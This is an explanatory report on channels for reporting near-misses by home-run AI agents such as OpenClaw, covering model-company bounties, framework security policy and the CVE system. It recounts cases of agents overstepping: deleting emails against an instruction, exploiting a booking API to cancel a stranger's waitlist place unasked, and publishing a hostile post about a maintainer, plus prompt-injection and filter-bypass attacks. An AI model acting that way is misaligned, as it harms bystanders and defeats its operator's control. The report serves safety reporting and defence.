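# Where hobbyists and independent builders of AI agents can report near-misses

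## Home-built agents and what counts as a near-miss

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Companies run many agents, and private individuals also run them at home by installing free software, connecting it to a model and giving it access to their own accounts. Such a person is the agent's operator. Sometimes an agent does something dangerous but no harm follows, which safety specialists call a near-miss. Airlines and hospitals have long collected near-miss reports from their staff. A hobbyist has no safety department, and one event may concern several companies and a stranger, so it is not obvious where to send a report.

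### How many individuals run agents

The best-known software for building agents at home is OpenClaw, an agent framework, which is a program that connects a model to tools, memory and accounts. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. By mid-February 2026, it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) showed 372,800 stars and 77,300 forks (copies that others can modify) on 19 May. Stars are only bookmarks, so installations are a closer measure of use. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported millions of installations within days of the project's sudden fame in January. It also reported a rush to buy Mac Mini computers among hobbyists who wanted a separate machine to run an agent continuously.

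The tools that people give to agents are easier to count. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, catalogued 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which an agent calls outside programs. The study separated tools that only read or analyse from "action" tools, which change something outside the agent by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

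"Use" here means downloads, about 78 million in total, and Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 tool packages to download figures. Each installation counts as a download, so a developer who sets up ten virtual machines may be counted ten times, while tools that run on remote servers are not counted. Software development accounts for 90% of the total. The figures therefore show what agents can increasingly do, but they are little evidence of how many people own one. For scale, the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 51% of US adults used no AI chatbot in February, let alone an agent.

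### The parties to one agent

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, separate an agent (a model plus the software that gives it basic functions such as memory) from an agent *instance*, which is that combination as one particular user has it, with its own history and tools. Two people who run OpenClaw on the same model have two instances, which may behave differently. Up to six parties stand around each one:

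- The model developer trains the model, as Anthropic trains Claude.
- The model host runs the model and answers the agent's requests. This may be the developer, a cloud company that rents the model out, or the operator's own computer.
- The framework project maintains the software that turns the model's output into actions.
- The plug-in author writes an add-on, for instance an MCP tool or one of the "skills" that OpenClaw users share.
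- The operator chooses all of these, grants the permissions and sets the task.
- The outsider owns the system or the data that the agent touches, usually without knowing that an agent is involved.

The operator may not know who caused a problem. The *OpenClaw* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, lists a case in which the security firm Bitdefender judged about 17% of a sample of OpenClaw skills malicious. Some searched for passwords and keys and sent them elsewhere. An operator whose agent leaked a password this way might well blame the model rather than the skill. An outsider can know even less. In another case on the same page, an agent published a hostile blog post about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, after he closed its proposed code change. The entry identifies neither the operator nor the model, so Shambaugh has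 no obvious party to complain to.

### Who can see what happened

An agent works in a loop. The framework sends the model the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model returns a message or a tool call, such as a command to cancel a booking. The framework carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. The record of these steps is called the trace.

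When the operator rents the model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a company's servers, each turn of the loop passes through those servers, so the host receives much of the trace, including any emails or web pages that the framework adds to the conversation. The host's terms and practices determine how long it keeps the text and whether anyone reads it. The host doesn't see what happens after the last turn, and when a call cancels a booking, it may not be able to tell whether the booking belongs to the operator or a stranger.

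An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may run entirely on the operator's own machine, in which case no model company receives any of this. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents on staff computers, describes two local signs of an agent: configuration files, which reveal an installed agent even when it is not running, and a tree of processes in which the framework starts tool programs and drives shells and browsers. Local tool programs run with the user's own permissions. These signs can show that an agent was there, but reconstructing what it did, and on what instruction, requires the trace.

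An outside service has only its own logs. If it requires a login, as Chan and colleagues point out, it can attribute an agent's actions to the account holder by default, though some services have only a pseudonym for that person. The log would show that an account cancelled a reservation, but would contain nothing about a model. So the operator is often the only one who can connect the instruction, the model's choice and the result. This is nearly always true for an agent running on a local model, and if the operator doesn't report the event, no one else is likely to learn of it.

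### Five terms

Writers on AI safety use the vocabulary of accidents loosely. The following meanings keep apart the things that different channels accept:

- A *near-miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not.
- An *incident* is an event that did cause harm.
- A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.
- A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a product that breaks its security and that someone can fix.
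- A *flaw* is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a safety, security or similar policy. It is the broadest of the five.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws the lines differently. It describes a sequence in which a hazard, also called an issue or flaw, meets an outside environment and becomes a situation, which then leads to an incident. The incident may be a "near miss" or a "harm event", so the paper's incident figures include events in which nobody was harmed. The paper also notes that, as of July 2025, the field had no agreed definition of an AI incident.

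### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and the conversation outgrew the amount of text the model could handle. The framework then compacted the conversation, replacing older parts with a shorter version, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she later called it a "rookie mistake" to have trusted a safeguard she had tried only on the test inbox.

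The loss was modest, and accounts of it vary. TechBriefly reported more than 200 deleted emails. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI news, puts the number in the hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted" to delete them. If the emails were deleted, Yue suffered an incident, and the threat to the rest of her inbox was a near-miss. The hazard, which existed before either, was that a safety instruction was stored only in text that the software could shorten. The OpenClaw project could repair this flaw if its reporting rules accept such a report. It is hardly a vulnerability, since nobody broke in and the agent used only the access its owner had given it.

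### The gym waitlist

Unlike Yue's agent, which damaged only its owner's property, Andrew Bird's agent affected a stranger. Bird works for Affinda, an Australian company that sells AI products to businesses. Because classes at his gym filled up fast, he set up OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to book them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) dates the case to 30 April 2026. It became public on 10 August, when the Australian broadcaster ABC reported the story of "Andrew".

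The gym used a vendor's booking software, and the agent discovered that the software's API accepted bookings months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives the fullest account of the reply. The agent reported that the API did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had tested this on the person in first place and that the cancellation "actually went through", which moved Bird up to third.

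He told the agent to undo the change, but it could not, so the stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the waitlist. The API checked that requests to make a reservation or join a waitlist came from the right member, and it rejected the agent's attempts with the error "403 Forbidden". Only the cancel command lacked this check.

Bird writes in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that he then had to tell the agent to email the software vendor. He says the email explained the vulnerability, suggested fixes and compared the broken commands with those that enforced the check. He received the draft over WhatsApp and answered "Yeah, send it". The vendor told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond to the broadcaster. Apparently nobody told the person who had lost the place, although the story was reported around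 the world and ASD (2026), Australia's cyber agency, published a notice about it the next day.

Many readers did not believe Bird's account. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, quoted the most popular comment in a Reddit discussion, whose writer distrusted Bird's claims because Bird sells AI products. In *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier took the case as a real instance of a danger he had long described as hypothetical. One commenter on the post asked why the bookings ran "months" ahead in one passage and "weeks" in another, and why a gym would expose its whole waitlist. Steinberger told Information Age that the newest models from the leading companies would usually refuse to act this way.

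The security researcher Florian Roth accepted the events but disputed the framing. He argued that Bird had asked for a place at the top of the list when no legitimate feature could provide one. The order of events matters here, and the accounts conflict. The Next Web, citing the ABC, puts the cancellation before Bird's question, which would mean the model tried out an attack unprompted. Information Age and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* put it after, which would mean Bird had at least pointed the model towards one.

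The reported flaw is believable, since a missing permission check on one command is an ordinary programming mistake. The removal is less certain, because the published evidence for it is what the agent wrote to its operator, and Bird's own article says only that the agent *could* cancel other members' reservations. The full trace and the vendor's logs would probably show whether the removal happened and in what order events occurred.

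If the account is accurate, the case contains three things to report, each to a different recipient. The missing check is a vulnerability in someone else's software. The vendor can fix it and should hear about it before the public does.

The model's behaviour is a different kind of flaw. The model tested a suspected hole on a real person's booking without asking and without knowing whether it could reverse the step. Anthropic could train against this, and OpenClaw could require confirmation before such an action, but there may be no single line of code to correct. Wei and Heim similarly distinguish, more generally, between security faults, which developers can patch, and unsafe model behaviour, which is probabilistic and harder to remove.

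Somebody lost a place in a gym class, which is a small incident. The same command would also have let the agent cancel the reservations of the two people still ahead of Bird, or perhaps any member's, but that larger harm did not happen. In *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), the OECD cites unfair access to classes as the reason for its classification, which covers the small harm but not the larger one. Bird's email dealt with the vulnerability, and none of the accounts mentions a report to Anthropic or OpenClaw about the agent's behaviour.

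Both operators work in AI, although each was using the agent for a personal task. Yue knew what compaction was, and her post on X drew nearly 10 million views. Bird could recognise an authorisation fault and knew that vendors expect such faults to be reported privately. A hobbyist without that background may have the same near-miss and not know what to call it.

### Why collect near-misses at all

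The usual argument for reporting near-misses is that they are much more common than serious accidents, so they provide more cases to learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety events did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and less than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near-misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Proponents also argue that near-misses have the same causes as accidents, and that luck or quick action prevents the harm. If Yue had been on a plane, the same lost instruction might have emptied her inbox. Witnesses to a near-miss also have less to fear from speaking up, and Wei and Heim report a consensus in the safety literature that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near-misses.

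In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Generations of safety managers treated this as a law and inferred that fewer small mishaps would mean proportionally fewer deaths. Critics, including the safety consultant Fred Manuele, replied that no one can check Heinrich's original records and that serious injuries have fallen more slowly than minor ones. The hospital figures don't fit the ratio either, since Heinrich's numbers make minor injuries about 9% of all accidents, half the hospital's share. The hospital counted only reported events, so its percentages depend partly on what staff thought worth writing down.

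This narrows the case for collecting near-misses but doesn't defeat it. Wei and Heim make the value for AI conditional on rates resembling those in other industries, and nobody has measured the rates for home-built agents. They also warn that product complaints can swamp a reporting system. A near-miss is useful if it shares its cause with a serious accident, which varies from case to case. We learn little about how agents come to destroy data from one that puts a dentist's appointment on the wrong day. But an agent that cancels a stranger's booking to see whether it can has shown a habit that would do far more damage in a hospital's appointment system, and a single report of it may be more useful than several hundred reports of misdated appointments.

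## Reporting to the model company or the agent software project

An operator whose agent has done something alarming will probably think first of the company behind the model, then of the project behind the software. Both can change how agents behave. But they built most of their reporting channels for security researchers, who look for holes an attacker could use, and for chatbot users, who want to complain about a piece of text. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that even among researchers who study AI flaws, many did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or did not know which one applied to a given flaw.

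### Forms and bounties at the model companies

Anthropic runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults, on the platform HackerOne. The rules it published there on 7 May 2026 cover the company's infrastructure and code. They exclude "issues related to model content and responses", such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). A tool call is also a response from the model, so the programme almost certainly doesn't cover an agent that deletes the wrong thing.

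Under Anthropic's bounty rules, reports of safety issues go to modelbugbounty@anthropic.com, with enough detail to replicate the problem. In July 2026, the Transparency Hub, where Anthropic describes its safety practices, listed usersafety@anthropic.com for "safety issues, 'jailbreaks', and similar concerns". Neither description mentions agents that do damage unprompted, though "safety issues" is broad enough to include them. The second address is the better choice for a hobbyist because Anthropic offers it to users in general rather than to bounty hunters.

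Anthropic has also paid for reports of faults in model behaviour. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a 2025 offer of up to $25,000 for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many topics. The aim was to find out whether a malicious user could get help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An operator with a near-miss has the opposite problem, because the model did something harmful that the user did not want.

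OpenAI comes closest to offering a bounty for agent near-misses. On 25 March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). One category covers an "agentic OpenAI product" that performs a potentially harmful action, provided the report indicates "plausible and material harm". A near-miss might qualify, since harm can be plausible without having happened. Another category is prompt injection, in which an attacker's text, hidden for instance in a web page, takes control of the agent. For this category, the reporter must show that the attack works at least half the time.

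OpenAI's bounty program could exclude hobbyists' reports because it covers problems in an "OpenAI product". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* names the Atlas browser, Codex, Operator and other ChatGPT tools. OpenClaw is someone else's product even when it runs on a model rented from OpenAI, so OpenAI could reject a report about it. The top reward of $7,500 is for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with a recommended fix.

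OpenAI's other routes require less from the reporter, but most of them are for reporting content. The form on its *Report Content* page is for policy violations and illegal material, and OpenAI asks for links to the material. OpenAI also describes report buttons for ChatGPT conversations, shared links, custom chatbots and advertisements, but these buttons do not appear in an agent that runs through the API. The best fit may be a feedback form on which OpenAI invites examples where its models "did not meet your expectations". The sender agrees that OpenAI may use the material for training and evaluation. OpenAI does not mention a reply on the form.

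Google started a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000. "Rogue actions" are first on its list of faults. OODAloop describes them as changes to someone's account or data that weaken their security or do something unwanted. In its example, an attacker could use a poisoned Google Calendar event to open smart shutters and turn off the lights. Google treats a model that goes wrong on its own as an alignment issue and leaves it out of the bounty. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes the company's security managers, who want such reports "via in-product feedback, and not through the VRP" (the Vulnerability Reward Program). An operator who talks to an agent over WhatsApp doesn't have access to Google's in-product feedback.

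The scope of these programmes is unclear even to people who follow them. SecurityWeek reported that Google's bounty excludes prompt injections, while Longpre and colleagues count three of Google's four categories of prompt attack as in scope.

### What a model company can do with a report

If the agent used the company's API, staff may be able to find the run in their logs. When a user complains that a safety check has repeatedly blocked a legitimate request, OpenAI Support asks for the model, how the user accessed it, the time and time zone, and the request ID, which identifies a single call to the model. The same details would help staff find a dangerous tool call if the company still has the text. An agent may call the model dozens of times during one task, so the operator has to find the request ID for the right call.

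Users do not always find the support channel. In the OpenAI forum thread *Just trying to help report errors*, a user called Toddd was looking for a form to report a wrongly blocked request. Someone replied that Toddd could use the support chat and conceded that the process was "more confusing than it should be".

Changing the model takes longer. Developers shape a model's behaviour by training it on many examples, so a single report rarely produces a specific fix, but it can suggest something to test. Alignment research by Anthropic (2026) cites the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh as a "real-world warning sign". Anthropic's staff then ran simulations with models from six companies to look for serious misbehaviour by agents. They knew about the case because it had become famous. A private report could be just as useful to them, but only if whoever reads it passes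 it on.

The company could also warn others. Anthropic belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share information about risks and which announced plans in 2026 to include more outside parties. However, Longpre and colleagues found that organisations do not by default pass on the flaw reports they receive. Anthropic also uses Claude to search widely used open-source software for vulnerabilities and privately notifies the maintainers. But that programme handles only what Claude finds in the search, so an operator whose agent comes across a security flaw in a gym's booking system should not expect Anthropic to tell the vendor.

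Reporting through the bounty can delay a warning. Anthropic's rules forbid the reporter from telling any third party about a vulnerability until the company gives written permission. This is reasonable for a vulnerability in Anthropic's own servers, but awkward if OpenClaw's maintainers need to know about the same event.

A reporter also gives the company evidence about their own account. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company usually responds to a suspected violation in ChatGPT by warning the user or blocking the request, and bans accounts for "egregious behavior" in very limited circumstances. Anthropic's *Safeguards* collection of help articles includes one on warnings and appeals.

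A trace like Andrew Bird's could look bad without context, since it would show an attack on a gym's software, made from his account and for his benefit. In its bounty rules, Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but it does not mention their accounts. A ban for one honestly reported accident seems unlikely, but the operator would do well to begin the report with what they asked the agent to do and when they stepped in.

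### Models that run on the operator's own machine

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If the agent ran at home, the developer also has only the operator's trace as evidence. The event is easier to reproduce in one respect, because the developer can load the exact same file and settings. A company that serves its model through an API may have replaced that version by the time someone investigates.

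A hobbyist who rents an open-weight model from a cloud company should report a near-miss to both the cloud company and the model's developer. The developer can train a better version but never saw the run. The cloud company may have the logs, though it usually did not train the model.

Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models, gives each model a page with a discussion tab. Anyone with an account can write publicly to the uploader there, unless the uploader has turned the tab off. Visitors can also report a page to Hugging Face. This works for malicious files and forbidden content, which Hugging Face can remove, although copies already downloaded will remain. But a model that occasionally does something reckless as an agent probably doesn't break the site's rules. Hugging Face is also a partner in FLARE-AI, the system Longpre and colleagues built for sending one report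 to several recipients.

Reporting channels vary by developer. Meta's 2024 acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1 listed separate contacts for problems with the model, risky output, security bugs and violations of the policy. A builder could report an agent's destructive act under either of the first two. DeepSeek's pages for its V3 and R1 models listed only a public issue tracker and a general email address for questions.

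A developer who takes the report seriously can add a warning to the model's page for people who have not yet downloaded it, and can train a later version to avoid the behaviour. Operators benefit from the new version only if they upgrade, and versions that other people have already modified and uploaded do not inherit the improvement. It is often faster to fix the framework, which can hold back a dangerous call from any model.

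### What OpenClaw counts as a security problem

OpenClaw appears to accept reports of any kind. It writes on its trust page, which sets out the project's security programme, that "Nothing is out of scope." The page covers the core software, the phone and desktop apps, third-party plug-ins, and ClawHub, the marketplace for skills. OpenClaw also acknowledges there that agents with overly permissive settings can do damage even without an attacker. People who don't know which part is at fault can write to security@openclaw.ai.

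OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, as it appears in a third-party copy from March 2026, is much stricter. For the fastest handling, a reporter must name the file, function and range of lines at fault, demonstrate the problem on the latest version, and explain why none of the policy's exclusions applies. Maintainers may close reports that don't meet these requirements. The policy excludes prompt injection unless it gets past one of the project's security boundaries, such as a login, a sandbox (a closed-off area that limits the damage programs can do) or the settings that determine which tools an agent may use.

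The two texts are easier to reconcile if "scope" on the trust page refers to the parts of OpenClaw that the security programme covers, while "scope" in the policy refers to the kinds of fault that count. The policy does not treat the model as trustworthy and assumes that hostile text can manipulate it, so safety has to come from the boundaries around the model. Bad behaviour by the model inside those boundaries therefore does not count as a security fault in OpenClaw.

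That position makes sense for security engineers and works well for the attacks they have in mind. Digital Watch's *ClawJacked flaw let attackers hijack AI agents through the browser* describes one such attack, which used a flaw the project later patched. A malicious website could connect to OpenClaw on the visitor's computer, guess the password by brute force and take over the agent. The position works in this case because the attack plainly crossed a boundary and there was code to repair.

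Under this policy, Summer Yue would have had to report her lost instruction as an ordinary bug, because OpenClaw does not count a sentence in a conversation as a boundary. For malicious plug-ins, another copy of the policy shows that OpenClaw also wanted proof of a bypassed boundary, and "not only malicious behavior from a trusted-installed plugin". The operator could still report a bad skill to ClawHub, which has its own repository.

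Both texts give low priority to reports that lack reproduction steps, demonstrated impact or advice on a remedy. OpenClaw explains that it receives many theoretical findings from AI tools, and that requiring a proposed fix filters them out. The March policy called the project "a labor of love" with no budget for bounties, so the project has reason to protect its maintainers' time. But the requirement also filters out reports from hobbyists who know what happened but not why. It may not stop many machine-written reports either, since an agent can produce advice on a remedy in seconds, as Bird's agent did for the gym's vendor.

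The trust page gives target times for reports that pass. The maintainers aim to answer critical reports within 24 hours and fix the fault within seven days, and to answer the least severe reports within 14 days. The severity scale does not measure damage to a stranger. A fault is critical if it lets an attacker run code remotely, get around a login or expose data on a large scale.

### Containing the event and saving the evidence

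OpenClaw's advice on what to do immediately after an event is more useful to an amateur than its reporting rules. Its *Operator incident response* starts with stopping the agent by closing the Mac app or ending the "gateway", the central program that connects the model to tools and chat apps. The operator then cuts off outside access to the gateway and restricts who can message the agent. If passwords or keys may have leaked, the operator replaces them, including those for the model company and chat apps. The operator then reviews the logs, the session transcripts and any recent settings changes that could have widened the agent's access.

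For a report, OpenClaw recommends collecting:

- the time of the event, the operating system and the OpenClaw version
- the session transcripts and a short extract from the log, with private details removed
- what the attacker sent and what the agent did
- whether the gateway was open to other machines.

The guidance is written for attacks. If there was no attacker, the operator should replace "what the attacker sent" with their own instructions, word for word. The list also omits the model's name and version, which a model company needs. OpenClaw writes its log to a temporary folder by default, and many computers empty such folders when they restart, so it is wise to copy the log before restarting.

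These steps protect the operator but don't help outsiders, such as the person who lost a place on the gym's waitlist. An operator who stops the agent should still keep its transcripts.

### The gym case in each channel

Bird's agent ran on Claude, so only Anthropic's and OpenClaw's channels were open to him. The other rows of the table would have applied if the same agent had used another company's model. All of them concern the agent's decision to test a cancellation on a stranger's booking.

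| Channel | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's bug bounty | Rejection: the rules exclude model behaviour |
| Anthropic's user safety address | Acceptance, if the report has enough detail |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Doubtful: OpenClaw is not an OpenAI product, and a lost gym place is hardly material harm |
| OpenAI's model feedback form | Acceptance, perhaps without a reply |
| Google's AI bounty | Rejection, with a referral to in-product feedback |
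| Discussion page of an open-weight model | Publication, but nobody has to respond |
| OpenClaw's private security channel | Closure: the agent apparently bypassed none of OpenClaw's boundaries |
| Public issue on OpenClaw's repository | A hearing, as a request for a confirmation step |

The last row is more promising than it looks, because the trust page already lists explicit approval for sensitive actions as a project goal. A public issue must leave out the flaw in the booking software, at least until the vendor has fixed it. None of these channels would have passed that information to the vendor, so Bird was right to have the agent email the vendor directly.

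Even where the case fits, having to reproduce the event is a serious hurdle. To repeat it on the real system, Bird would have had to let his agent cancel another stranger's booking. The responsible alternative is to build a mock booking service with the same missing check and run the agent against that, but many hobbyists could not do this.

Chance makes a near-miss harder to reproduce. If it happens in one run out of 20, an operator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. Someone who tries five times will probably see nothing and may conclude that the report is worthless. A model company can run the test thousands of times, so it makes more sense for the operator to send the original trace and let the company repeat the test.

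One outside project did seek this kind of behaviour. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) collected cases of agents that pursued unintended or unsafe goals. It received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine, about 3%. People will evidently send in such cases when invited, but this project also wanted clear, reproducible examples. A contest can be that selective, whereas a channel for near-misses also has to accept reports of events that happened once, on a home computer, and that the user cannot reproduce.

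## The CVE system: numbering faults that can be fixed

Each company and project keeps its own file on a fault, so two of them may be working on the same fault without knowing it. Software security solved this problem with a shared catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each entry has a number, such as CVE-2026-25253, and a short public record. MITRE, an American non-profit, administers the programme, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) funds it.

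### From a report to a record

Many organisations can assign these numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, list software vendors, open-source projects, bug bounty providers and national response teams among the possible numbering authorities. Each has a defined scope, which for a vendor is usually its own products. Supervising bodies called Roots handle disputes, and authorities of last resort cover whatever falls outside every other authority's scope.

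The authority whose scope best fits the fault gets the first chance to assign a number. It decides whether the report describes one vulnerability, several or none, and gives the reporter any number it assigns. Once it has made the number public, it has 72 hours to publish the record. If nobody ever discloses the fault, the authority must reject the number.

The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Some of the finer points matter for agents at home:

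- An insecure default setting normally counts, especially if its effect would surprise users. A well-documented risky setting that the operator switched on does not.
- Deliberately malicious code does not count, so the password-stealing OpenClaw skills that Bitdefender found would not get numbers. A legitimate program that someone has tampered with may get one.
- A product that was never publicly available should not get a number, which excludes scripts that hobbyists write only for themselves.

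A CVE record must name at least one affected product, normally with its versions, and give the type or cause of the fault. It must also include a description and a link to a public page with details, and it should list the fixed version if there is one. Security staff use the records to decide what to patch, and scanning programs compare them with the software on a computer. A hobbyist can use them to check whether their copy of OpenClaw is older than the fixed version.

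### How severity is scored

A record may also include a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, still common, the scorer first rates how easy the attack is, based on whether it works over a network, needs special conditions, requires an account or depends on a victim's help. The scorer then rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each answer has a fixed weight.

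The missing check in Andrew Bird's gym software is a simple example. An attack works over the internet under ordinary conditions and needs no help from the victim, but the attacker presumably needs a member's account. The score for ease of attack is therefore 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or 2.84. If the only damage is a limited change to data, the score for damage is 6.42 × 0.22, or 1.41. The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 4.3, which is rated "medium".

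The questions about ease all assume an attacker. CVSS has no input for how often a model does something harmful that nobody asked for.

### Requesting a number as an individual

A hobbyist who finds a software fault should first check whether the vendor or project is on CVE's public list of partners. If it is, the request for a CVE number goes to that vendor or project.

GitHub can assign the number for a project that it hosts and that has no authority of its own. The finder reports the fault privately through the repository's security page, if the maintainers have enabled this. A maintainer then drafts a security advisory and asks GitHub for a CVE number, so the finder depends on the maintainer's cooperation. GitHub also gives each advisory its own identifier, so an advisory can exist without a CVE number.

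MITRE is the last resort for requesting a CVE number, and the CVE Program's contact page links to a request form open to vendors and "other vulnerability finders". Some private authorities also take requests. VulDB, for example, asks finders on its *CVE Numbering Authority* page to make sure that no other authority is already handling the fault.

An authority of last resort may assign a number without warning the vendor, to save effort. The deadlines also favour finders who have already gone public. If the fault is public and the closest authority does not answer within 72 hours, a Root must take over the decision. For a private report, the rules specify only a "timely" response, and a finder who is told that no vulnerability exists has to start a dispute. Getting the 72-hour deadline does not justify a hobbyist publishing a dangerous fault.

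A change in August 2026 helps finders by requiring each numbering authority to offer a way to request a number without terms that would obstruct publication. An authority that does not offer one loses its right to handle requests first. A model company that is a numbering authority therefore cannot keep that right if the only way to request a number is through a bounty with a strict secrecy clause.

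### The programme in late 2026

The number of CVE records is growing fast. *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives 48,171 records for 2025 and a spring forecast of about 70,000 for 2026. The programme had already published more than 67,000 by mid-September, according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026). *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports a forecast of 96,000 by the end of the year, about twice the 2025 total. AI tools that search for vulnerabilities account for part of the increase.

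At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Daniel Larson of CISA described growing queues at the authorities of last resort. These authorities often have to decide on incomplete information and rely on vendors that are also overloaded. The queues are bad news for amateurs, who are likely to need these authorities when they find a fault in an abandoned project or a small vendor's product. But Jerry Gamblin, who made the spring forecast, warned the forum against talk of an apocalypse. He argued that CVE exists to name vulnerabilities and that only a small share of them require urgent action.

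The records also vary in quality. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, told Starks that a growing share of new records lack a machine-readable identifier for the affected software. Without one, a scanner may fail to match the record to a vulnerable program.

The programme's funding looks safer than it did in 2025, when CISA extended MITRE's contract one day before it expired. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million. In January 2026 the programme's board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to an article reposted on longform.social. However, daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured easing fears of repeat crisis* describes the new contract as opaque even to board members. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that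 Congress has considered giving the programme a firmer legal basis, and that officials have warned against rules that would make it hard to adapt.

CVE has few rules specific to AI. A numbering authority must not assign or refuse a number solely because a product uses AI. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft playbook on when faults in AI products should get numbers, with prompt injection as one of its main subjects. The working group behind it stressed that most problems arise in the applications built around models rather than in the models themselves.

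The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets participating AI companies assign CVE numbers for six months to faults they find in other people's software. They must supply reproducible evidence, have a human validate it and check for duplicates. The pilot does not cover dangerous behaviour by the companies' own models.

### An OpenClaw vulnerability

The CVE system was built for faults like CVE-2026-25253, which let an attacker use a malicious link to take control of someone's OpenClaw agent. The fault was in OpenClaw's code, so the maintainers could correct it and users could protect themselves by installing the corrected version.

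OpenClaw has had many such faults. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The gateway, OpenClaw's central program, accounted for 121, and OpenClaw's connections to chat apps for 119. Only 11 concerned the text the model reads, such as instructions and web pages. OpenClaw's security policy excludes most prompt injection, so this small number is weak evidence that models rarely go wrong.

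Another 77 advisories concerned the filter that decides which commands an agent may run. Suwansathit and colleagues trace these to the mistaken assumption that software can reliably identify a command from its text. People found many ways around the filter, and CVE's rules recommend a separate number for each independently fixable fault, so one bad design decision can produce dozens of numbers. Separate numbers help people who install patches, but for someone who wants to know why agents fail, the shared assumption matters more than the individual bypasses.

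### The fault in the gym's booking service

The missing permission check also qualifies under CVE's rules, even though the software runs on the vendor's servers. CVE has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services.

A CVE number would be less useful in this case, because the vendor's repair reaches every gym at once and the gyms have nothing to install. CVE's rules encourage disclosure when a vulnerability could cause significant harm or requires action by others, and a lost place in a gym class fits neither condition well. If the vendor fixes the check without announcing it and nobody else publishes the details, there will be no record.

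Even a complete record would describe the missing check and perhaps give its score of 4.3. There would be no reason to include the part that makes the case interesting to other operators, which is that an AI agent found the hole and reported using it on a stranger.

### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Suppose an operator asks an agent to draft replies to some emails and wait for approval, but the agent sends them straight away. No attacker is involved and no program has malfunctioned, since the email account allows sending and the framework correctly carries out the model's command.

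The affected product and version are hard to identify because the model's behavior may depend on its settings, the framework's instructions, an installed skill and everything in the conversation so far. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it, but that most reporting systems collect only the model's name. Even with these details, it may be impossible to name a fixed version. A new model that sends emails too early once in 2,000 attempts is much better than one that does so once in 20, but unlike repaired code, it still has the fault.

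Chance makes the event hard to reproduce, as with other near-misses, and the inbox will have changed by the next attempt.

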